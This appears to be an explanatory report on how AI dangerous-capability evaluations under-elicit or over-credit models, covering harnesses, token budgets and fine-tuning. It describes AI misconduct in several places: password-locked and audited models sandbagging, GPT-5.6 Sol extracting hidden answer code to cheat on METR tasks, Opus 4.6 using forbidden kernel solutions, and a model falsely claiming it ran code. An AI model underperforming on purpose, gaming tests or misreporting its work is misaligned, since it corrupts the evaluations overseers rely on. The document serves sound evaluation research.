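GPT-6.2's two scores differ by 30 points even though the weights were the same. The adapter gives the model material from its own earlier work, not the rules of any game, and one adapter helps across many games that the model hasn't seen. If we judge the adapter by the standards that apply to a prompt, this is strong evidence that the model could already learn such games.

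The adapter doesn't seem to have raised the score by using more computation. ARC Prize found that on games GPT-6 Astra solved with both the adapter and the standard harness, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

The adapter does supply memory. In the standard harness, deciding what to write down is part of the test, and ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to manage with its own notes. ARC Prize also wants to test every company's models under the same conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its official scores on these grounds, though there was a dispute over whether it had used an older type of interface that lacked useful features.

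So the answer depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure whether GPT-6.2 can work out an unfamiliar game, nearly all of the 30 points are ability that the standard harness hid. But 70.3% is the fairer measure of how well the model chooses what to remember, because the adapter does part of the choosing. Even then, some of the missing points may reflect unfamiliarity with the note-taking format, which training on that format could fix, and comparing the two harnesses can't separate this from poor note-taking.

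A dangerous-capability evaluation is usually closer to the first question, since someone misusing a model can choose whichever harness works best. The adapter score is then the relevant one, and subtracting the adapter's contribution would be a mistake.

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that supplies more help by letting the model write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrols. The model wrote this code itself, so the programs are evidence of its ability, but the computer that ran them did searches the model would otherwise have had to do in text. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

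## Can fine-tuning replace the search for a good prompt?

Fine-tuning can replace much of the search for a good prompt, but it needs good examples and a suitable format. When researchers deliberately hid a model's ability, training the model on a single correct answer often restored most of it. Weak examples restored less, and a chess experiment suggests that training in an awkward format can leave part of an ability hidden. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove the model already had the ability.

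### Why training should work

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights until good answers are likely under whatever prompt the tester uses, whereas a prompt has to make them likely with the weights fixed. If the model already has the ability, a little training should be enough to make the model use it.

In the mixture account, training on correct answers changes the distributional prior. In the earlier example of careful and careless authors, increasing the weight on careful ones from 10% to 90% would raise accuracy from 27% to 83% without any header.

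Roger makes the same comparison in his 2025 talk *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, using GPT-3 as a historical example. He says that giving the model a few examples or telling it that it was an expert was "a bit hit or miss", while training it to follow instructions worked much better.

*The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* (2023) separates two cases. ("Sandbagging" here means any performance below a model's ability, intentional or not.) If testers can do the task themselves, they can write correct examples and train the model on them. If they can only check whether the task has been done, they have to wait for the model to succeed and then reward it, which is harder because a model that never succeeds gives them nothing to reward. Both kinds of training also assume that the model doesn't resist being trained, as *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) explains.

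### Password-locked models

Testing this argument takes a model that certainly has an ability it doesn't show. *Password-locked models* (2023) proposed making one by training a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, then ran the experiment in three steps:

1. They took a strong model, usually one they had first trained to do the task well.
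2. They trained a much weaker model to imitate it, so that the weaker one at least attempted the task.
3. They trained a copy of the strong model to give strong answers when the prompt contained the password and to copy the weak model's answers when it didn't.

For programming, the strong model had 7 billion weights and the weak one 1 billion. The password was a sentence before and after the problem that described it as special and in need of careful reading. Most other prompts contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so the model had to learn to respond to the right one.

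The password gives no information about how to solve a problem, so the locked model's score with the password shows what it can do. A tester who doesn't know the password can be judged by how close they get to that score.

Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on programming, maths and explaining bugs in code. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, required a few hundred examples. The answer to a four-option question gives the model at most two bits of information, while a full solution gives it much more information about the kind of answer to produce and is harder to memorise.

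In the MMLU result, training also worked where prompting had not. The locked model answered badly even though each prompt included a solved question with the right answer, but it answered better after training on more such answers.

Training on one kind of problem often restored performance on others too. According to Roger, a model fine-tuned on maths solved about 30% of the maths problems, and one fine-tuned only on programming solved about 28% of them. Transfer also occurred when each subject had its own password, though on MMLU it varied by subject.

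But whether training on one task improves performance on others depends on which tasks the model was locked on. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied two locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. The first underperformed on many tests, and training it on a single example from almost any of them raised its scores on the others. The second underperformed only on a set of computer-security puzzles. Training it on examples from other tests barely changed its puzzle score, but training it on one solved puzzle raised that score by 35 points. A tester who can't write examples of the task they want to measure may therefore miss an ability, even after successfully training the model on related tasks.

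### Weak examples and missing examples

The quality of the examples matters more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B, the locked models scored higher than Llama-7B but often far below their own scores with the password. More examples of the same quality didn't close the gap.

When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, it fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier, weaker version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their result weakens the conclusions drawn from such a test.

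They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples. In one version, the locked model wrote answers to 640 problems, the software picked the best 64, and the model trained on those, repeating the cycle 50 times. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining bugs. It did much worse on maths, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution because the weak model it imitated was so bad.

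Reinforcement learning needs successes to reinforce, so the model's starting success rate matters. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a round of 640 answers will contain about six successes. At 0.01%, the chance of even one is about 6%. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model to output random tokens, reinforcement learning did not improve it.

Imitating a somewhat better weak model made reinforcement learning work well on maths too. Training first on a few mediocre examples had the same effect, by giving the model enough early successes to build on. Training on such examples is useful when people can write a passable answer but not a very good one.

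### A harder lock

Other researchers later compared more methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a tougher kind made with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal states when the password is missing instead of only training it to copy weak answers. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous science and on programming problems.

Besides few-shot prompts, the researchers tried prefilling, where the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. This is close to how people used base models. They also tried activation steering, the method that recovered half of Chess-GPT's lost performance.

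| Task and lock | Few-shot prompts and prefilling | Activation steering | Fine-tuning on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, ordinary lock | Worked | Failed | Worked |
| Multiple choice, circuit-breaking | Worked fairly well, especially together | Failed | Worked |
| Programming, circuit-breaking | Failed | Failed | Worked |

A tester who tried only multiple-choice questions might have concluded that good prompts were enough. Programming was a harder test, perhaps because the model has to stay in the right state while it writes a whole program rather than a single answer letter.

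Training the models not to refuse requests also unlocked the programming ability, without requiring correct solutions to the test problems. But when Taylor and colleagues tried this on their models, refusals fell to almost zero and most test scores got worse. They note that earlier experiments often used training data much closer to the test. Training on the task itself has worked better so far.

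### Chess in the wrong format

In a chess experiment, fine-tuning did not make up for a bad prompt format. Researchers fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat version of GPT-3.5, to choose good moves. Some prompts gave the game so far as a single record, while others split it into chat turns, with the user and assistant alternating moves.

Before training, small differences in wording mattered a lot. The rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% with the best prompts to just over 25% with the worst, and adding examples of how to write a move made the rate much higher. As the argument for fine-tuning predicts, training removed most of the differences among the single-record prompts, and the resulting models tended to choose the same moves.

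Models trained on split games still made more illegal moves than those trained on single records. They also seemed to play differently, since their choices matched those of the single-record models less often. All the models started from the same weights, so the split format apparently kept some chess ability hidden through training.

Neither group matched the completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which made illegal moves in at most about 0.25% of positions. That gap is weaker evidence of hidden ability, because the two models were trained differently and the chat version may have been worse at chess. The quality of the legal moves also differed less clearly than the number of illegal ones.

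Critics made several reasonable objections. The researchers may not have trained on enough games. OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably used a light version of LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Chess is also an unusual skill, because GPT-3.5 was probably trained on a huge number of games in one exact notation. A different layout could make it worse at chess, which wouldn't happen with skills it had learned from more varied text.

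The result is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning generally fails. It better supports a narrower point, which the critics largely accepted, that one fine-tuning run doesn't set an upper limit on what a model can do. The training method, the format and even the random seed can affect the outcome. A tester who works hard on fine-tuning may still get further than one who works equally hard on prompts.

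A more precise conjecture from the list-sorting rerun is that fine-tuning on k examples should beat an elaborate prompt, even when that prompt beats putting the same k examples in the context. Here k is roughly the number of examples a person would need to understand the task, and a prompt is "elaborate" if it contains extra text that wouldn't help a person solve the task, such as fake Python code around a list.

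List sorting turned out to be a poor place to look for a counterexample because the fake code didn't help there. The chess experiment doesn't settle the question either, because its main comparison is between two fine-tuned models, while the conjecture is about how a fine-tuned model compares with a prompted one.

The Qwen maths experiments provide some support, since reinforcement learning largely erased the differences between prompt formats for the smaller model. But that took far more training than a handful of examples, so it supports the general idea more than the conjecture.

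### Are deliberate locks like natural ones?

A password lock may be too easy to undo. The researchers have usually trained the model to do the task well shortly before locking it, so the strong answers are still easy to recover, and the lock is a simple rule about one phrase. The results give some evidence of this. On two of the four main tasks, training on even a few of the weak model's answers slightly raised the locked model's accuracy, although those were the answers it had learned to copy.

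Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this worry with small models that had to apply a sequence of invented functions to four digits. Some models learned the functions before the lock was added, while others were trained with the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the number was still small.

Another of their experiments, which used language and notation instead of a password, is closer to the cases in which a base model infers the wrong context. The model gave strong answers to maths problems in English with ordinary mathematical notation, and weak ones in Spanish with plain-text notation. Fine-tuning on a few good Spanish examples restored its performance, even though it had never seen a good answer in that format during locking. This is the opposite of the chess result, and it suggests that fine-tuning can sometimes overcome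 an unfamiliar format.

A deeper difference, according to Roger, is that a locked model was trained on strong answers to the kind of problem it later fails, whereas a natural latent capability might come from combining skills that never appeared together in training. He suggests taking a model that is good at both maths and Welsh and training it to do badly at maths in Welsh, while leaving both skills otherwise intact. The test is whether fine-tuning then restores its ability to do maths in Welsh.

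Natural cases may be easier than locked models in one way. Training a locked model pushes the probability of strong answers toward zero, while a distributional prior usually leaves them some probability, so reinforcement learning has successes to reinforce from the start. This advantage disappears if the prior makes good answers extremely rare. Greenblatt and colleagues also consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate ones.

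The best recent evidence on natural cases concerns behaviors rather than abilities. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained only a small share of the available weights in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the theory that a model needs less change to show a behavior it already has. An earlier large search had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. On the researchers' own ordinary test prompts, the model didn't make false claims about code either.

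Training 5% of the LoRA weights on examples of false claims had 64% of the effect of training all of them. The same method had no effect for anger or drug recommendations, though the model learned every behavior when all the weights were trained. Nobody had deliberately planted the false claims, so this is good evidence that light training can bring out something that ordinary prompts miss. It is weaker evidence about skills, because a model may be unable to solve a hard problem, while any competent model can write a false sentence about running code.

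### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

A tester who sees a score jump after fine-tuning still has to decide what the training did. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much the model had to learn. Let ℓᵢ be the model's penalty on example i just before it trains on that example, and L the final model's average penalty on new examples. For n examples, the excess description length is

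EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L),

where the sum runs over all n. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is the extra cost of predicting the answers while the model was still learning, compared with predicting them using the finished model.

Suppose two models start out guessing on four-option questions, for a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end up giving the right answer 90% probability, for a loss of about 0.15 bits. The first model reaches 90% after one example, while the second improves steadily over 1,000 examples.

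| | Before training | After training | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability already present | 25% | 90% | About 2 bits |
| Ability taught | 25% | 90% | About 925 bits |

The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the second model needed about 500 times as much information. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports this kind of gap in real models, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes a single example was enough.

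*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits the number of trained weights instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If each weight stores 16 bits, 100 of them hold 200 bytes, about as much as a long sentence. That is too little to contain a skill like solving varied science questions, so most of the skill must have been in the other weights.

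Improvement after fine-tuning on a small amount of information can still be misleading. Part of the early improvement may come from learning the answer format, which Donoway and colleagues treat as separate from gaining an ability. A single example can also contain the whole solution. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one won game of tic-tac-toe brought most of their models close to a perfect score, including ones that nobody had locked. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves in the example, much as a model can answer correctly when the prompt tells it to output 57.

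Other gains are harder to interpret. One of their unlocked models gained 10 points on a difficult science test after training on one example. The model locked only on security puzzles gained 35 points from training on one solved puzzle, but just 13 from the password. Either the training brought out ability that the password didn't, or it taught the model something useful about the test. They also kept the version that had the highest test score during training, which will have inflated the gains somewhat, as reporting the best of many prompts does.

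### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) lists prompting and task-specific fine-tuning as the two common approaches to elicitation. Prompting is more convenient because developers can test many abilities with one model that has no safety refusals, whereas they have to fine-tune for each task separately. Taylor and colleagues still recommend training on the task itself for now, as a precaution against hidden underperformance.

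Evaluators have another reason to fine-tune models with published weights. Anyone can train these models further, so evaluators need to know what they could do after training, whether the training reveals an ability or adds one. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b for this purpose before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to get the highest scores they could in biology and cybersecurity, assuming an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing.

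Fine-tuning substantially raised many biology scores. On one set of written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version passed the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute the overall improvement partly to ending refusals and partly to greater ability. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and it beat OpenAI's o3 on only one of the four in-house biology tests, by one point.

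In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made little difference. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model solved none of the longer simulated network exercises without hints. Several other methods, including giving the model more attempts at each step, added no more than four points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model hadn't reached the "High" capability threshold in either field.

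The small gain in cybersecurity could mean that the model had already shown most of what it could do in the ordinary tests, or that the fine-tuning wasn't good enough. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their harness simple. Many failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early, so a better harness might have helped where further training on security puzzles did not.

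## How much have dangerous-capability tests missed?

Some tests have missed most of what a model could do. GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 beginner hacking exercises in a basic set-up, and 79 after researchers improved its prompts and tools and gave it several attempts. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best models could usually complete hacking tasks that take an expert about 2 hours, and tasks that take about 14 hours when given 20 times as many tokens. But better elicitation sometimes changed almost nothing, and some high scores came partly from cheating.

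### The InterCode hacking exercises

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. *InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 exercises from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice site. The model types commands on a virtual computer, reads the output and submits the flag when it finds it.

GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 exercises in the original tests. In March 2024, Google DeepMind's dangerous-capability evaluation (Phuong et al.) reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81, which suggested little hacking ability. That September, an agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of 100 with purpose-built interactive tools. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, then solved 81 of 85 with simpler methods (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024).

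We can't infer how much DeepMind missed from the rise from 24 of 81 to 81 of 85, because Turtayev and colleagues tested only OpenAI models. They also dropped 15 exercises, mostly because these needed websites that were no longer available. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, its 72 successes were 85% of the remaining exercises, and Palisade's lead was about 11 percentage points instead of 23.

Their own runs separate the effect of newer models from the effect of better testing.

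| Model and set-up | Exercises solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic set-up, one attempt | 40 |
| GPT-4o, basic set-up, one attempt | 26 |
| o1-preview, basic set-up, one attempt | 49 |
| GPT-4o, basic set-up, ten attempts | 43 |
| GPT-4o, better prompts and tools, five attempts | 79 |
| Same, with o1-preview writing the plans | 81 |

In the basic set-up, o1-preview solved 9 more exercises than GPT-4, while GPT-4o solved 14 fewer. Better testing of GPT-4o added 53 solved exercises. More attempts alone accounted for 17 of these, which fits DeepMind's observation that its agent could often produce the right action but didn't rank it first.

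Turtayev and colleagues also changed one part of their best agent at a time. Most of the changes correspond to problems that users of base models had already run into.

| Change to the best agent | Solved | Base-model lesson |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | |
| No fixed format for commands and answers | 73 | Poor answer format |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | Too little computation |
| No planning step | 78 | Unclear task, too little computation |
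| No extra software installed | 78 | None |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | None |

The exercises give only cryptic hints, so the planning step had the agent list the available files and then write a plan based on them. The losses of three or four exercises from removing individual parts may be partly luck. They don't add up to the whole gain, perhaps because one part can make up for another. For instance, a model without a particular program may write its own.

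The extra software has no real precedent in base-model prompting, because a prompt can't let a model open a file or run a program, however clearly it describes the task. An installed program also does some of the work itself, but an attacker could install the same program.

Memorised answers could have inflated the scores. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the exercises, it got nine right, though seven of these looked easy enough to solve in a turn or two. Excluding all nine would still leave GPT-4o with 70 successes, far more than the original 26. Memorisation probably explains some of the difference between OpenAI's models and Gemini, but probably not most of GPT-4o's improvement.

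Like InterCode-CTF, a Meta hacking test understated what models could do. Turtayev and colleagues cite work by Google's Project Zero, a security research team, that used a better agent to raise scores on one part of the test from 5% to 100%, and on another from 24% to 76%. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes more generally that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a testing configuration unless it also describes how those capabilities were elicited.

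### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a hacking test may represent a very different improvement from a ten-point gain on a maths test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common scale based on how much more computing a developer would have to use in training to get the same improvement.

Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing C, and a better prompt then raises its score. Let C′ be the computing needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the better prompt. The compute-equivalent gain is

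C′ / C.

One of their estimates uses GPT-3's results on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. With solved examples in the prompt, the version with 6.7 billion weights did better than the 175-billion-weight version with none. OpenAI had trained both on 300 billion tokens, so the computing was roughly proportional to the number of weights:

175 / 6.7 ≈ 26.

Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 26 because the smaller model outperformed the larger one rather than just matching it. On two other tests, the same method gave a gain of only about 2. They estimated a gain of about 9 for chain-of-thought prompting on school maths problems, because written reasoning improved the 62-billion-weight PaLM more than scaling it up to 540 billion weights did.

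These figures are rough. The definition assumes that every model is trained as efficiently as possible, but GPT-3's largest version was probably trained on too little text for its size. A better-trained model might have matched its score with less computing. The estimate also depends on the quality of the prompt without examples. If that prompt was as poor as the one in the original translation test, a clearer instruction might have produced much of the same gain.

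A very large value can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900 for InstructGPT at following instructions, but no gain on many other language tests. Scaling up a base model is an extremely inefficient way to make it answer requests, so the 3,900 partly measures how badly the base model handles an unclear task.

The scale works worst for agents and tools. A language model that can't run commands can't complete most InterCode exercises at any size, so there may be no C′ to calculate. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no estimate for many such improvements. They found that the extra training needed for the methods they surveyed typically amounted to less than 1% of the original training, so a low test score can become outdated without anyone building a new model.

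### More tokens, longer tasks

Agents can keep working until they finish or reach a limit set by the tester. In early 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular checked whether common limits were too low. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of its private hacking tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. The average attempt at the higher limit cost about $10, which even a poorly funded attacker could afford.

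The effect is larger when the score is a time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI had estimated an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and acknowledged that this limit understated what leading models could do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares that limit with one of 50 million tokens.

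| Model | Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | Horizon at 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Leading models, fitted trend | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A lower limit also makes progress look slower. For models from the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. An increase of that size would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months.

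The lesson from base models that applies here is that a test can miss a capability by allowing too little computation. A bigger token budget lets an agent try an approach, notice that it failed and try another. AISI found that newer models gained more from the extra tokens, much as only the larger base models had gained from a chain of thought. Unlike those base models, the agents could also run each idea and see the result.

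Larger budgets help more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests, with budgets well past the usual limits. The gains are averages across models.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
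| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. The usual token limits on the two programming tests were already high, so the small gains there don't show that tokens are unimportant. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on those tests when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench is better evidence of a limit to what more tokens can do, because scores stopped rising even though its usual budget was tiny.

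Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from telling the models whether each answer was right. They could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and one correct answer was enough. Resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Most users couldn't give such feedback on expert questions because they don't know the answers, but a hacker often can because the target system shows whether an attack worked.

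A low turn limit can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that with a limit of 300 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol performed best, but its lead over another OpenAI model narrowed at 600.

### A better harness or a newer model?

In February 2026, a change of harness more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's best result on a test of AI research skills. The task was to speed up a kernel, the low-level code that does a model's calculations. Anthropic reports a best speedup of 190 times with its standard harness and 427 times with an experimental one. It estimates that an expert needs about 8 hours to reach a speedup of 200 times and about 40 hours to reach 300 times. By that estimate, changing the harness raised the result from just under a working day of expert effort to more than a working week.

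Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools, as well as the model's ability, were limiting performance. We can't tell from the two speedups which base-model lesson applies, because a harness can change the model's memory, instructions and tools at once. Opus 4.6 also used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test, which is a reason to check unusually high speedups.

The result didn't settle whether the model was dangerous. Both speedups were above the 100-fold threshold Anthropic had set for this test, and the company considered most of its automated research tests too easy to rule out the next risk level. It relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether three months of better harnesses and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Five initially said this was likely or already possible, but none held that view after Anthropic asked them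 to clarify. Anthropic still described its conclusion as less certain than for any earlier model.

For comparison, *Claude Opus 4.6*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, reports a 399-fold speedup for the newer Claude Mythos Preview. On this one task, the experimental harness helped Opus 4.6 slightly more than switching to the newer model would have.

But newer models can also bring gains that better testing of the old one is unlikely to explain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, used the success rate from the best harness the company tried, so a badly chosen harness is a less likely explanation for Sol's low score. That report also found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe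 vulnerabilities found by GPT-5.6 Sol, so anyone who tested only the newer model could have dated the ability one generation too late.

Large differences between harnesses appear in ordinary tests too. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) cites a result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of a set of software bugs with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation. Starace then compared three harnesses on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and found that Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions varied by 28 points between them.

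That figure leaves out attempts affected by a software fault. Counting them as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. The simplest harness also had a different web tool from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than the planning steps. The results didn't support Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend least on the harness. GPT-5.5 varied by only 4 to 6 points, but on the harder questions Opus 4.7 varied more than smaller Claude models.

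### When better elicitation changed little

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the two coding agents did not clearly reveal more ability than METR's generic harnesses, even though Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised them for their own models. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each agent came out ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's harness in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon.

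Some of the failures looked like the old problem of a model inferring the wrong context. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with messages to a user who didn't exist, such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." Codex usually works in conversation with a user, but METR's tasks had to be finished without one. A harness that works well for customers can therefore be a poor choice for a test.

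Turtayev and colleagues similarly found that Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of action and keeps the most promising, did no better than their simpler agent, which had already solved all but four exercises. More reasoning doesn't always help either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 corrects an earlier statement about a simulated business, where Fable 5 did best at "high" effort rather than "max".

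These results suggest that a simple, working harness can bring out most of what a model can do on some tasks, and that a more complex one is not necessarily better. METR's earlier work on GPT-4's harness also added only a few points. But other changes might have helped more, as keeping the model's reasoning did on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Scores that were too high

Trying harder to elicit a capability can also produce successes that don't show the intended ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a small example from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. A better check for cheating flagged nine more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways, and Anthropic lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. With several agents working together, the corrected score was 82.07%, a gain of about 8 points, which is much larger than the correction.

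The problem was far more serious when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its simple loop. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
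|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been available. Counting it as success credits the model with software skills it didn't use, much like giving it credit for an answer the prompt supplied. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

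## What should an evaluator do to avoid under-elicitation?

An evaluator should work out why a model fails on practice tasks, fix every cause that isn't a lack of ability, and then run the improved set-up once on held-out tasks. The result is still a minimum estimate of the model's ability, so the evaluator should add a margin for what other people may later get it to do. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and the EU's code of practice agree on much of this, but nobody has a well-tested rule for how much effort is enough or how big the margin should be.

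### Two things a test can bound

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a person could get out of a model by prompting it, training it or building a harness for it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous a model might be if an input in ordinary use triggers behavior that the tests didn't.

The first kind depends on how the evaluator's people compare with the attackers. Redwood imagines a red team (staff who play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber the lone terrorists they stand in for and are more skilled, and both groups can read the same published research. But if the developer published the weights, the red team would have to stand in for everyone in machine learning, which no red team can do. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the evaluator can repeat the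 test as methods improve.

Most base-model tricks bear on the first bound, because people add solved examples or ask for written steps on purpose, and a misuser can do the same. Fake documents also bear on the second bound, because real documents contain similar cues. Codex, for example, wrote worse code after seeing buggy examples, even though nobody had asked it to. By the same mechanism, a model that does mediocre work on a bare test question might do better inside a code base written by experts, even if no user is trying to get better work from it. So the test should include realistic files and harnesses as well as clever prompts.

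Fine-tuning helps with the second bound because the evaluator doesn't have to guess the cue. Redwood describes two ways fine-tuning can still fail. A model trained on five dangerous tasks and tested on five others may underperform on just one of the test tasks, and the training might never correct that. Human demonstrations can also teach a worse strategy than the model's own. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so a model trained to copy the humans might do worse.

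### METR's guidelines

METR (2024) published step-by-step guidelines aimed mainly at the first bound. The evaluator works on a development set of tasks and keeps a test set for the end. The evaluator first gives the model the best available harness, with at least a command line, room for a chain of thought and some way to manage long tasks. If the new model follows instructions noticeably worse than its predecessor, the evaluator must do more work before testing.

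The evaluator then reads the failed runs and sorts the failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | During development | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off the instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Fix it without tailoring the fix to these tasks | Leave it, if the evaluator tried to fix it earlier |
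| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make a serious attempt to fix it | Leave it |

When a model's habits cause a spurious failure, an attentive person with no expertise should be able to spot it, and the errors should consistently go in the same direction. For example, a model that always assumes a task is easier than it is has a habit that a little training might fix. If it errs in both directions, poor judgment is the more likely cause.

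In several of the spurious failures METR lists, the model seems to infer the wrong context. It waits for confirmation from a user who isn't there, or writes instructions for a human instead of doing the task.

Development ends when no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has either dealt with every major kind of failure, or fixed the five most important causes and seen new ones appear. The evaluator can still repair spurious failures during the final test. Counting them as successes makes the score a cautious upper estimate for the set-up, because a model that refuses a task might also have failed it. This estimate is useful as long as the evaluator also reports the score without those runs.

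METR adds checks on the evaluators. A low score on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. If throwing out or repeating runs lowers the total score, somebody may be gaming the test. Evaluators should also try the whole procedure on a model with known abilities, and could try it on a password-locked model to see whether the lock lowers the final score. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to improve it.

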